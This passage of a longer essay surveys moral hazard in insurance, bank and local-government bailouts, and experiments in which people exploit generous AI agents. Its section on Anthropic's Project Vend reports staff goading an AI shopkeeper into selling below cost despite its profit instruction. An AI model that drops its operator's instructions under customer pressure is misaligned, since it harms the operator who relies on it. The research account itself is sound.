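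This is weaker evidence of moral hazard than the American studies provide. Raschky and Schwindt couldn't observe what governments expected or how well they had prepared, so they used past development aid as a proxy for expectations and the number of deaths as a proxy for preparation. Aid can also replace a government's own spending even when the government doesn't expect to be rescued. If donors pay for a warning system, the government can sensibly spend its money on schools. To separate the effect of aid from its causes, the 2009 version used differences in countries' oil and gas resources and in how often they voted with the United States at the United Nations, but oil and gas may affect a country's safety in many other ways.

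### Other reasons people don't insure

Charity hazard probably explains only a small part of why so many people lack disaster insurance. *Time vs State in Insurance* reports a randomised trial in Kenya that offered crop insurance to farmers who grew for a particular buyer. Of the farmers who had to pay in advance, 5% bought it, compared with 72% of those who could have the buyer deduct the premium from their earnings at harvest. Take-up of the second offer was highest among poorer farmers. Farmers were assigned to the offers at random, so differences in expected relief can't explain the gap. The causes included lack of cash, a tendency to put off costs, and doubt about whether the other party would honour the contract.

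People may also underestimate the risk. Rahim (2025), in *Climate deniers shun flood insurance, Federal Reserve economists say*, reports that a study by four Federal Reserve economists links climate denial to a reluctance to buy flood insurance. Insurance and climate experts dispute this, and one told Rahim that there were "a bazillion other reasons" for not buying it. Experiencing a flood seems to lead people to protect their houses, for example by fitting valves, more than to buy insurance. In the German surveys, owners who had suffered flood damage were 29 percentage points more likely to have protected their houses, but only six points more likely to have insurance.

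Habit and confusion also affect whether people insure. Flood insurance was once standard or compulsory in East Germany and Baden-Württemberg. Two decades later, homeowners there were still about 17 percentage points more likely to have it than similar owners elsewhere, nearly twice the difference linked to expecting relief. Almost 70% of the homeowners surveyed said they had flood insurance, while the insurance industry put the figure for all German households at about 35%. Andor and colleagues suspect that many respondents thought their ordinary home insurance covered floods. People who make this mistake may need charity after a flood even though they weren't counting on it.

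A guarantee would affect these causes differently. A flat grant would help people who can't afford insurance. The delivery driver could easily pay her $400 fire premium out of an extra $20,000 a year, so more people might insure even if they also became more confident of relief. A grant wouldn't correct a mistaken belief about the risk or about what a policy covers. Some people might also drop their insurance because the grant let them afford their own repairs, but that would be an income effect rather than moral hazard.

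## Bailouts and risk-taking

A household that skips flood insurance saves a small premium and can still lose a lot in a flood. A bank's owners may gain much more from carelessness, because they keep the profit if a gamble succeeds, and a rescuer may pay most of the loss if it fails. Economists have therefore closely studied rescues of banks, firms and local governments.

### The soft budget constraint

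Around 1980 the Hungarian economist János Kornai described how socialist states covered the losses of the firms they owned. Managers knew this and cared little about profit, so inefficient firms multiplied. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint, which a firm, bank or government has if it expects a rescue when it overspends or fails.

The usual explanation for bailouts is political, since closing a factory puts voters out of work. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) shows that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up bailing out borrowers. Suppose an entrepreneur asks a bank for $1 million. If her project is good, it will pay off within a year. If it is poor, it will need a second million and then return only $1.3 million. She knows which kind it is, but the bank doesn't.

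A project that costs $2 million and returns $1.3 million is not worth funding. After a year, though, the bank can't recover the first million, and spending a second million will bring in $1.3 million, so it pays. The entrepreneur gains from running a project that gets finished, even one that loses money, so she applies for the loan knowing that her project is poor. She would not apply if she believed the bank would stop funding the project after a year.

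Dewatripont and Maskin propose dividing the capital among several lenders. If the first bank has only $1 million, it must persuade another bank to make the second loan. The second bank can't see how carefully the first has looked after the project, and it wants a share of the return. With less to gain, the first bank makes less effort, and the finished project might be worth only $900,000. A second loan no longer makes sense, so poor projects do stop after a year and people who have them don't apply. But very good projects may also lose their funding if they take two years, so a system of small lenders favours quick returns.

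A single AI provider that controlled all the money would resemble the one large bank. If it were good at turning failing projects around, a second payment would be worth making more often, and people would have more reason to expect one. If it could recognise poor projects before the first payment, the problem would disappear.

### Gambling with borrowed money

A bank has 10 of its own money and 90 borrowed at no interest. It can choose a safe project that returns 105 or a risky one that returns 130 or 70 with equal chance. The risky project returns 100 on average, so the safe one is better for the economy as a whole.

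| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 105 | 100 |
| Owners' average share if the government guarantees the lenders | 15 | 20 |
| Government's average loss under the guarantee | 0 | 10 |
| Owners' average share without a guarantee | 15 | 10 |

With a guarantee, the lenders accept 90 back whichever project the bank chooses. The safe project leaves the owners with 15. The risky one leaves them with 40 or nothing, an average of 20, so they choose it. When it fails, the government pays the lenders the missing 20. On average, the owners gain 5 from the gamble and the government loses 10.

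Without a guarantee, lenders to the risky project would get only 70 if it failed. To get back 90 on average, they would demand 110 if it succeeded. The owners would then receive 20 or nothing, an average of 10, so they would prefer the safe project.

Ending a guarantee makes banks more careful only if lenders can see what the banks do with their money. If a bank's owners could borrow on the terms for the safe project and then switch to the risky one, they would gamble even without a guarantee. Lenders who foresaw this would demand 110 from every bank. The safe project returns only 105, so a bank could make a profit only by gambling.

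The guarantee is dangerous because the owners keep the gains and have little of their own money at risk. If the government took everything they made above 15, the risky project would bring them 7.5 on average and they would choose the safe one. They would also choose it if they had put in more than 20 of the 100 themselves. Regulators require banks to hold capital partly for this reason.

A guarantee can also make a bank more careful. Suppose the bank will earn future profits only if it survives. If those profits are worth more than 10 to the owners today, they will choose the safe project even with the guarantee. Economists call the present value of these profits the bank's charter value, and guarantees increase it by letting a bank borrow more cheaply. Economists can't tell from theory alone whether this effect is stronger than the incentive to take risks.

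### When everyone takes the same risk

In the example, the government guarantees the lenders in advance, but often nobody has promised anything and banks have to guess whether a rescue will come. Farhi and Tirole (2012) argue in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that whether it comes depends on what other banks do.

Banks in their model can invest more by taking on short-term debt, but they will then need new loans if a crisis comes. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. This takes money from savers and makes borrowing cheaper for firms with poor projects. Some of that harm is the same no matter how many banks are in trouble, so a rate cut is worthwhile only when many are.

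If cutting rates does 50 units of harm and each bank failure does 10, the central bank will let four banks fail but will cut rates to save six. A bank that takes the risk alone can therefore expect to fail in a crisis, but it can expect help if many others take the risk too. When many do, a cautious bank earns less than its rivals. This is collective moral hazard, and it resembles Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, in which the government builds a levee only if enough people have built houses there.

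Farhi and Tirole add that banks will try to get into trouble at the same time. A bank that fails alone gets no help, so it has reason to hold the same assets as other banks, whereas an investor would normally want something that does well when everything else does badly. If some banks take a risk because they misunderstand it, a rescue becomes more likely, which gives better-informed banks more reason to take the same risk.

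Breaking up large banks doesn't help in this model, because many small banks that make the same bet leave the central bank with the same choice as a few large ones. Farhi and Tirole instead recommend limiting short-term debt before a crisis, starting with the banks the authorities would be most tempted to rescue.

The years before the 2008 financial crisis partly fit this account. Many large banks had promised to support separate investment vehicles that had almost no capital of their own and typically borrowed for less than a month at a time. In January 2007 these vehicles' borrowing equalled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of ABN Amro's. The banks weren't necessarily counting on a rescue, since they may have thought short-term loans would always be available.

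### What banks do when they expect help

Germany provides some of the best evidence because a court case, not a crisis, ended a guarantee there. Until 2001 the state guaranteed the debts of the country's savings banks, which lend mainly to households and small firms. Commercial banks complained that this was unfair, and a European ruling that July led Germany to phase out the guarantee by 2005. *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2010) covers 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006.

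After the ruling, the savings banks dropped their riskiest borrowers. The average borrower's credit score, which the researchers calculated from company accounts, improved by 7.5%. The average loan shrank by 17%. The remaining borrowers paid nearly half a percentage point more in interest, although they were safer. Banks that had taken more risk before the ruling changed more. At German banks that had never had the guarantee, credit risk tended to rise over the same period, which included a recession.

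The savings banks belonged to local governments and had a legal duty to serve their communities, so private profit can't fully explain their earlier lending. Their creditors had little reason to care how risky the loans were. Some of the firms that lost credit may still have been worth lending to, in which case the fall in risk also did some harm.

Another paper on the same reform, *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, reaches the opposite conclusion. It finds that the savings banks' borrowing costs rose because the larger state banks in their network passed on their higher costs. The savings banks' charter values fell, and the banks took more risk. Gropp and colleagues' evidence on business lending is persuasive because it comes from the borrowers' financial accounts, but the disagreement leaves the reform's overall effect on risk uncertain.

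Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied rescues across the German banking industry from 1995 to 2006. About 8% of banks got into serious trouble each year. Roughly three-quarters of those received capital, usually from a fund run by their banking association, and the rest had to merge with healthier banks.

Dam and Koetter first estimated how likely each bank was to be rescued if it got into trouble. They separated expectations of rescue from the bank's own riskiness by using local political conditions, such as state elections, around which rescues were less common. They then tested whether banks that could expect help got into trouble more often. A two-standard-deviation increase in the expectation of rescue, from low to high, raised the yearly chance of serious trouble from 6.6% to 9.4%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and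 moral hazard* (2011), an increase of that size took the chance of rescue from 38% to about 89%.

The method assumes that local politics affects risk only through rescues. That is questionable, because local politicians often sit on German banks' supervisory boards and may encourage the banks to lend. The earlier version also compared the tools that supervisors use. Measures aimed directly at a bank's managers, such as dismissal, reduced moral hazard. Penalties reduced it less, and warnings did not reduce it.

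The American government invested $205 billion in 707 financial institutions during and after the 2008 crisis. *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) identified 416 publicly traded institutions that had applied for this aid, 329 of which the government approved. The paper compared the approved banks with similar ones that the government had turned down.

Banks approved for bailouts didn't clearly lend more, but they moved towards riskier mortgages, corporate loans and securities. Their ratio of capital to assets improved by 13.6% relative to the other banks, while their risk of default rose by 21.4%. Regulators' ratios largely didn't reflect this added risk because the banks mostly swapped safer assets for riskier ones within the same category. For example, a bank could grant more mortgages to people borrowing a lot relative to their incomes.

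Risk rose by a similar amount at banks that won approval but never took the money. This suggests that approval itself mattered, perhaps because banks and investors took it as a sign that the government would probably help again. The main difficulty is that the government didn't choose banks at random and may have approved ones that were about to become riskier anyway. However, Duchin and Sosyura got similar results when they used banks' political connections to isolate the effect of approval. Part of the gap between approved and rejected banks also came from the rejected banks lending more cautiously.

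Bailouts don't always lead banks to take more risk. Duchin and Sosyura cite a German study in which banks generally took less risk after receiving capital. Those banks were among the weakest 7% in the country, had no choice about accepting the money, and came under close supervision. The American programme was voluntary and tended to reject weak banks, so approval signalled confidence in a bank.

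Letting one bank fail may not make the others careful. Hett and Schmidt found that investors paid less attention to the risks of individual financial firms after the rescue of Bear Stearns in March 2008, and almost none after Lehman Brothers failed that September. The government had refused to save Lehman, but the panic that followed led it to rescue many other firms, so investors could reasonably conclude that it wouldn't risk another such failure. Buchanan's "strategic courage" means refusing help now so that people don't expect to be rescued later, but the refusal to save Lehman may have strengthened that expectation.

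A standing procedure for closing banks may be more believable. *Effects of the EU Resolution Framework on Moral Hazard and Market Discipline* found that after the euro area set one up, banks that could previously have expected bailouts reduced their risk more than other banks did.

### Local governments that overspend

Rescues can also encourage borrowing where nobody makes a private profit. Local politicians can take credit for a new swimming pool while taxpayers across the country share the cost. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) studies 1,408 discretionary payments that Sweden's central government made to local governments from 1979 to 1992. It estimates that moving from a hard budget constraint to a soft one, where a local government expects help, increased its debt by more than 20% on average.

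*Assist or desist?* describes how Sweden later offered grants to 36 municipalities in financial trouble on condition that they first cut costs and balanced their budgets. Such a condition makes waiting for a rescue less attractive, because the municipality has to do most of the unpleasant work before it receives any money.

### Why a rescue can still be right

Some rescues prevent losses that nobody's carelessness caused. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100 and holds loans that will return 105 if it waits, but only 70 if it sells them today. The depositors will all get their money if they wait, but if they rush to withdraw, the bank can pay only the first 70 of what it owes. Anyone who expects a rush therefore has reason to join it, so a sound bank can fail just because people expect it to.

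A government promise to pay every depositor removes the reason to rush to withdraw. If people believe the promise, the government never has to pay, and the bank's loans return 105 instead of 70. Refusing to help so as to deter future risk-taking would waste 35 and hurt depositors who had done nothing wrong, as well as firms that rely on the bank for credit. Farhi and Tirole accept that the authorities had few options once the 2008 crisis had begun, so they emphasize limiting risks beforehand.

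Officials may have only a weekend to decide whether a bank is sound. Silicon Valley Bank in California had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The United States insures deposits up to $250,000, but more than 90% of the money deposited at the bank was uninsured. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. On 12 March the authorities promised to repay in full all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank in New York. The agency that insures deposits later estimated the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at about $16 billion and charged it to other banks.

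Officials stressed that they weren't rescuing the shareholders, but that penalty may not be enough to deter risk-taking. In the earlier example, the owners also get nothing when the risky project fails, and they choose it anyway because their lenders are safe. Large depositors now have less reason to check what their bank is doing, even though the authorities didn't promise to protect them next time.

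The loss of discipline may be small, because many of Silicon Valley Bank's customers kept far more than $250,000 there until its last days, apparently without checking its finances. It is also hard to measure, since interest rates and supervision were changing at the same time. The rescue probably stopped runs on other banks, but nobody can observe how many banks would have failed without it.

### How far people on guaranteed support resemble banks

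Few people can borrow nine times what they own to make a bet, as the bank in the example does. The main exception is buying a house with a 10% down payment. A guaranteed income could also let people borrow more. If the delivery driver could pledge a lifelong grant of $20,000 a year to a lender, it would cover the repayments on a 30-year loan of about $307,000 at 5% interest. In the Texas and Illinois trial, recipients' debts rose by only about $1,800, but they received less than $20,000 a year, and only for three years.

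Individuals also keep their gains. Suppose the driver has $20,000 in savings and can stake it all on a coin toss that pays $36,000 or nothing. This is a bad bet, because it pays only $18,000 on average. If the government brings anyone with nothing back up to $10,000, she ends up with $23,000 on average, at an average cost to the government of $5,000. She might still refuse, because she lives on this money and can't spread the risk as a shareholder can. By the ln(wealth) rule from the earlier examples, the bet is worth about as much to her as a certain $19,000, which is less than the $20,000 she already has.

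Someone with $10,000 or less in savings could gamble it without risking a lasting loss, because the government would replace everything they lost. The temptation to gamble is therefore strongest among people with the least to lose, as it is among banks with little capital. A flat grant with no rescue doesn't create this temptation, since the gambler bears the whole loss. Protection against losses can also encourage worthwhile risks, such as starting a business.

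People can take the same risks without coordinating. Before 2008, many Americans with poor credit took out mortgages whose interest rates could rise, and during the crisis the central bank's rate cuts helped them as well as the banks. If millions of people borrowed against their grants to buy shares in the same few AI companies, a crash would ruin them all at once. A government that could have refused to help one reckless investor would find it harder to refuse millions of voters and their lenders.

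Lenders may be a bigger danger than borrowers. If the government paid off people's debts whenever they fell into hardship, banks could lend without checking whether borrowers could repay. The banks would then be in the same position as the guaranteed lenders in the example, even if the borrowers did not intend to exploit anyone.

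## How people respond to generous AI in experiments

The evidence so far comes from people dealing with governments, charities, banks and one another. The delivery driver might behave differently towards an AI, because she might feel no guilt about exploiting it or might find it harder to fool than a caseworker. Nobody has tested an AI that guarantees people a living, but researchers have let AI systems divide money among players and have paired people with generous machines. Others have built mathematical models of populations of people and AI.

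### A pool that players have to refill

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, came closest to testing an AI provider. In their online game, groups of four people shared a pool of flowers worth money. The pool starts with 200 flowers. In each round, a "manager" divides flowers from the pool among the players, who each decide how many to keep as earnings and how many to put back. Whatever they put back grows by 40%, but the pool can never hold more than 200. If it runs out, the game is over. The first games could last up to 40 rounds, though players didn't know the number.

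Suppose the manager gives each player 50 flowers. If they all put back about 36, the pool grows back to 200, and each of them can keep 14 flowers a round indefinitely. A player who keeps all 50 earns an extra 36 immediately, but the pool holds only 150 in the next round.

In most of the first games, the manager followed a fixed rule that combined equal shares with shares based on what each player had just put back:

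player's share = *w* × (pool ÷ 4) + (1 − *w*) × pool × (player's last return ÷ everyone's last returns).

With *w* = 1, everyone gets an equal share. With *w* = 0, shares are proportional to the number of flowers each player puts back, and *w* = 0.5 gives the two rules equal weight. As long as the pool is below its limit, each flower put back adds 1.4 flowers to the next round. The player who put it back gets all 1.4 under the proportional rule, but only 0.35 under equal shares, with the other 1.05 divided among the other three players.

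The table gives this figure for each rule, followed by the results from 40 groups in each condition.

| Rule | What a player gets back next round for each flower returned | Games with all four players active at the end | Games with anyone active at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.35 | 5% | 5% |
| Mixed | 0.875 | 30% | 30% |
| Proportional | 1.4 | 0% | 60% |
| Trained AI | Varied | Probably 55% | 65% |

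Under equal shares, most pools soon collapsed. This was moral hazard in the sense used so far, because when a player kept an extra flower, most of the loss fell on the other three. Under the mixed rule, a player who put back a flower still got less than one flower in return.

The proportional rule works almost like a private savings account that pays 40% interest. This gives players a strong incentive to put money back, but anyone who puts nothing back gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing left to contribute and are out for good. Inequality was high because several players typically dropped out early, sometimes leaving one person with the whole pool. These games scored just under 0.4 on the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything.

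Unlike a flat grant, an equal share of the pool shrinks when people contribute less. Players also chose how much to contribute, whereas a government can make people pay tax. The game therefore probably overstates how fast a tax-funded grant would collapse. The pool also depends entirely on human contributions. If machines refilled it, a player who kept all 50 flowers would take nothing from anyone in the next round.

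### What the trained AI did

Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred games and built neural networks that imitated the players. They then trained an AI manager in games with these virtual players, using reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a system adjusts its behaviour to raise a score. The score was the total that players took home over the whole game, with no reward for equality.

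When 40 new groups of people played with the AI, their combined earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, the most productive of the fixed rules. Inequality was also lower, at just over 0.2. At least one player was still active at the end of 26 of the 40 games. According to the paper, all four players were active in "55% of these", which fits 22 of the 40 games better than any whole number out of 26. But on average over the game, the AI didn't keep clearly more players active than the mixed rule did.

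The AI shared flowers roughly equally when the pool was full. When the pool was low, the AI favoured players who put more back and often gave nothing to those who had kept everything. It usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made a generous offer that let them take part again. Large offers also tended to come before large returns, which suggests that the AI was encouraging people to contribute as well as rewarding them afterwards.

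The AI's refusals resemble Buchanan's "strategic courage" on a small scale. The AI was trained on whole games, so it could learn that refusing someone now might raise everyone's earnings later. Refusal did little harm because an excluded player missed only a few rounds of a game that paid pennies, whereas someone who missed five rent payments could lose their home.

### A rule that players could understand

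Koster and colleagues also wrote a simple rule that roughly copied the AI. It uses the same formula, but *w* now depends on how full the pool is:

*w* = (pool ÷ 200)²².

The large exponent means that the rule is generous only when the pool is nearly full.

| Flowers in the pool | Part divided equally | Share of a player who put nothing back |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
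| 150 | 0.2% | Almost nothing |

A player who keeps all 50 flowers while the others put back 36 each cuts the pool to 150 and gets almost nothing in the next round. The other three can bring that player back, but only by putting in about 48 of the 50 flowers they each then receive. Koster and colleagues found in simulations that forgiving players sooner worked less well, because the returning players received too little to contribute properly.

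In a second experiment, people earned about as much under the simple rule as with the AI, and their earnings were more equal. A retrained AI later produced higher earnings than the simple rule, but they were again less equal. Players clearly preferred the simple rule. They thought it was fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and would rather have played with it again.

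That preference is hard to interpret because the players got a full explanation of the simple rule but not of the AI's behaviour. They read only that the AI manager aimed to make all players as much money as possible. They may have disliked the lack of explanation more than the AI's decisions.

In a further experiment, groups played three games in a row. Their earnings rose from the first game to the third with the retrained AI but fell under the proportional rule, which suggests that players did not learn to exploit the AI as they got to know it. But the players were online volunteers in Britain and the United States who spent about half an hour on the task. People with a lifelong guarantee would have far more time to look for weaknesses and far more to gain from finding them.

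Qin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, found a similar pattern in a computer simulation with no human players. The simulated players belong to many small, overlapping pools and tend to copy neighbours who do well. Equal shares reduced cooperation almost to zero. Proportional shares kept about half of the players cooperating, but inequality was very high, with a Gini score of about 0.65. A trained AI planner got nearly everyone to cooperate, with a Gini score of about 0.3.

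Contributing requires a minimum amount of resources in this simulation, so people who run short can't cooperate even if they want to. A successful rule has to keep people with few connections from running short, while limiting how much builds up around people with many. The result supports Koster and colleagues' explanation of why purely proportional rules fail, but it can't confirm how real people would behave.

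### Playing against a machine that always cooperates

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people repay kindness from AI agents built on large language models. Its 1,152 participants played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before each choice. In the main version, they knew whether their partners were human.

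Some people played with agents that tried to help them and that almost always cooperated. Others played with selfish agents, or with "fair" agents that balanced their own interest against the common one but slightly favored their own. People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other humans, less often with the helpful agents, and least often with the selfish ones.

Participants rated the helpful agents as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners, so distrust doesn't explain why people took advantage of these agents. Expectations about other participants may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues paid people a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in the same condition had cooperated. Guesses were highest among those who played with fair agents. Among those who played with helpful agents, some expected others to return the kindness and some expected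 them to exploit it. People who expected more cooperation also cooperated more themselves, as the theory of work norms would predict. However, they made their guesses after the games, so they may have guessed partly to justify what they had already done.

The fair agents sometimes broke their promises, and people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke theirs. This pattern comes from pooling the three kinds of agent, which also differed in their aims and in what they wrote to people, so it doesn't show that an AI should break a few promises to earn respect. The more useful finding is that people cooperated less with unconditionally kind agents than with kind agents that showed some self-respect.

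Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) found in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* that people's response to a generous machine depends partly on where they live. In their trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves with nothing for their partner. The table shows how often second players chose the equal split.

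| Country | Human partner | AI partner |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 34% |
| Japan | 66% | 56% |

Fear of being exploited doesn't explain why Americans exploited the AI, since it had already trusted them when they made their choice. When Americans were the first player, 78% of them trusted the AI. Those who had exploited an AI in this game or in a prisoner's dilemma felt little guilt, rating it 0.7 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 2.5 in Japan.

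The ten-point gap in Japan could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest tendency to exploit machines there too. The evidence that the two countries differ is stronger. Karpus and colleagues collected the Japanese data in 2021, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot, and compared them with an earlier American study. Attitudes in both countries may have changed since.

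### Who loses when someone exploits an AI

People may exploit machines because they think nobody gets hurt. In *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023) varied who received the machine's earnings. About 1,200 Americans took part, and most made a series of choices between a selfish split of money and one that was better for their partner.

| Partner | Who receives the partner's money | Generous choices |
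|---|---|---|
| Human | The partner | 30% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24% |
| Machine | The machine's programmer | 24% |
| Machine | The machine itself | 13% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9% |
| Machine | Participants got no information | 14% |

People's behavior depended more on whether a human stood to lose than on whether their partner was a machine. When von Schenk and colleagues didn't tell participants whether a human would lose money, they behaved much as they did when the machine kept the money. They seem to have believed whatever best suited their own interests. Of 160 earlier experiments the researchers reviewed, 132 had also left out this information, so some of the exploitation in those studies may reflect a reasonable guess that no person would lose anything.

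This matters for a guarantee because an AI provider could hide the fact that taxpayers are paying. If the driver claims more relief than she needs from a fund her neighbours pay for, they lose, but she might feel she is only taking money from a machine. If the money really does come from machines and nobody else needs it, her lack of guilt is more reasonable.

### Unconditional and discriminating AI in a population

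The experiments last minutes, but people's habits may shift over years as they copy one another. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) models a population of people and AI agents who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. "Samaritan" AI agents always cooperate, while "discriminatory" ones cooperate only with people who cooperate. People sometimes copy those they meet, and are more likely to copy someone who is doing better.

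Suppose that a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 2. A Samaritan AI gives 2 points to cooperators and defectors alike, so cooperators end up with 1 and defectors with 2. A discriminating AI gives points only to cooperators, who still end up with 1, while defectors get nothing.

Samaritans can still increase cooperation because people may copy them. A discriminating AI does whatever its partner does, so it never gives a defector a cooperative example to follow. The result depends on how closely people watch payoffs. If someone considers copying a partner who earns 1 less, the probability of doing so is

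1 ÷ (1 + e^β),

where β measures how much earnings matter to the person. With β = 0.1, people copy the poorer partner 48% of the time. With β = 5, they do so less than 1% of the time.

The paper's equations imply that AI agents must make up the following shares of a very large population before everyone comes to cooperate.

| How much people care about earnings when copying | Samaritan AI | Discriminatory AI |
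|---|---|---|
| Little (β = 0.1) | About 10% | More than 50% |
| Moderately (β = 1) | About 63% | More than 50% |
| A lot (β = 5) | About 99% | More than 50% |

The advantage of Samaritans therefore depends on the assumption that people readily copy machines. In this model, even a person who pays no attention to earnings copies an AI half the time, and nobody can ignore it. The Americans who exploited a trusting AI without guilt seem unlikely to take it as a role model. The advantage of discriminating AI holds only if it can always tell who is going to cooperate. As with strategic courage, its mistakes would hurt people who can't work.

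In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents*, Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues (2026) applied similar ideas to the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the model, proposers offer either 50% or 10%, and receivers either accept anything or insist on 50%. Each role has 100 people, plus some AI agents.

AI receivers that refused low offers increased fairness much more than AI proposers that always offered half. A single such receiver was enough to bring the human population to fair offers when people gave little weight to earnings. When people gave earnings very heavy weight, it took about 58 of these receivers, and generous AI proposers on their own had no effect.

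The generous proposers fail because they give half to everyone. A receiver who would have accepted 10% does as well with them as one who insists on 50%, so people have no reason to become stricter, and human proposers can keep making low offers. Strict receivers make low offers costly by refusing them. Song and colleagues also tried AI proposers that offered half only to receivers who would refuse less. These worked better than the generous proposers or the strict receivers when people attended closely to earnings, because insisting on a fair share now earned receivers more. But they gave the least to the people who asked for the least, so this approach would be poorly suited to guaranteeing provision for everyone.

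### An AI that can only cooperate

In these two models, the AI agents are players themselves, and their number is fixed. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) asked what happens if people choose an AI to act for them. A "moral" AI can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one can also defect. Each side sees which type the other has chosen before they play a prisoner's dilemma.

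The paper illustrates the model with a game in which each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one side defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In the model, some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do the same. Nobody can tell which type their partner is. Without AI, conditional cooperators cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population.

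Suppose conditional cooperators make up 40% of the population. Without AI, everyone defects and earns 1. Once the moral AI is available, 70% of conditional cooperators adopt it because it shows others that they will cooperate. Average earnings then rise to about 1.3 for conditional cooperators and about 2.1 for selfish people, who gain more because they can defect against anyone with a moral AI.

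Ao and Wu assume that the more successful type slowly becomes more common. As the share of conditional cooperators falls, so does demand for the moral AI. The process stops when conditional cooperators make up one-sixth of the population, down from 40% at the start. By then nobody uses the moral AI and everyone earns 1 again.

Letting people refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unconstrained can prevent this. In one equilibrium, even selfish people adopt the moral AI because they would otherwise have no partners. Everyone then earns 3, so neither type has an advantage. But other equilibria still favour the selfish, so the option to refuse helps only if enough people use it in the right way.

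The decline happens because the moral AI exposes its own users to exploitation. An AI that distributes public money wouldn't do this directly, since the provider bears the cost of its generosity. But if willing contributors funded it, they would end up poorer than people who took the money and gave nothing. The model also assumes that people adopt whatever values bring material rewards. The Cherokee children who grew up with casino payments became more conscientious, which is a reason to doubt that the link is so simple.

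### A shopkeeper that gave too much away

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7, one of its language models, run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with real discretion over goods and prices (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The model was instructed to make a profit, and Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes a warning in the instructions that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

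The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* attributes the store's losses to discounts and prices below cost. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that mischievous employees had goaded Claude, the shopkeeper, into selling goods at a substantial loss, particularly tungsten cubes.

In a second trial, Anthropic used newer models and gave the shopkeeper an AI boss, Seymour Cash, which set goals and approved plans. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, and that the shop became profitable, although manipulation was still a problem. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be credited to the newer models alone.

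The customers were well-paid staff who enjoyed testing the machine's limits and didn't need goods like tungsten cubes. The shop is still a useful warning about giving an AI discretion, because the driver would then have a reason to learn which stories persuade it. Customers talked the first shopkeeper out of following a clear instruction to make money. Both trials used models from 2025, so they are poor evidence of how easily people could persuade a current one.

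### Help that replaces learning

Generous help can also leave people less able to manage without it. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high school pupils different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. One group used GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, through an ordinary chat page. Another used a version instructed to protect learning by giving hints without revealing the answer. A third group had no AI.

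| Help during practice | Practice results compared with no AI | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Hints only | 127% better | About the same |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot tended to use it as what the researchers called a "crutch", completing more problems but learning less from them. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that the pupils who got hints did far better in practice but no better on the test than those who had practised alone. The hints therefore largely prevented the harm but added no lasting benefit.

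This isn't moral hazard in itself, since the pupils bore the consequences of learning less, though they may not have noticed them at the time. But it could lead to a Samaritan's dilemma if a provider later supported adults who had never learned to support themselves. Similarly, if an AI did all the exercises in the driver's electrical course, she might pass and still be unable to wire a house. She would then depend on the guarantee more than she had expected.

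The damage appeared only when the researchers took the AI away. If it had remained available and reliable, the pupils might have needed the skill less, as people with calculators need long division less. How much the lost learning matters therefore depends on whether the help is permanent and whether people need the skill to check the AI's work.

The two chatbots fit Sescon's distinction between help that replaces effort and help that adds to it, because an answer makes the pupil's own work unnecessary and a hint is useful only to a pupil who keeps working. Later research is consistent with this. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged pupils, concludes that AI mentoring can help pupils manage their own learning if it is prevented from giving answers. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing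 body of evidence that pupils use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning. One of the researchers worries that the same "cognitive surrender" may be happening in writing and science.

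## Whether abundance removes the problem

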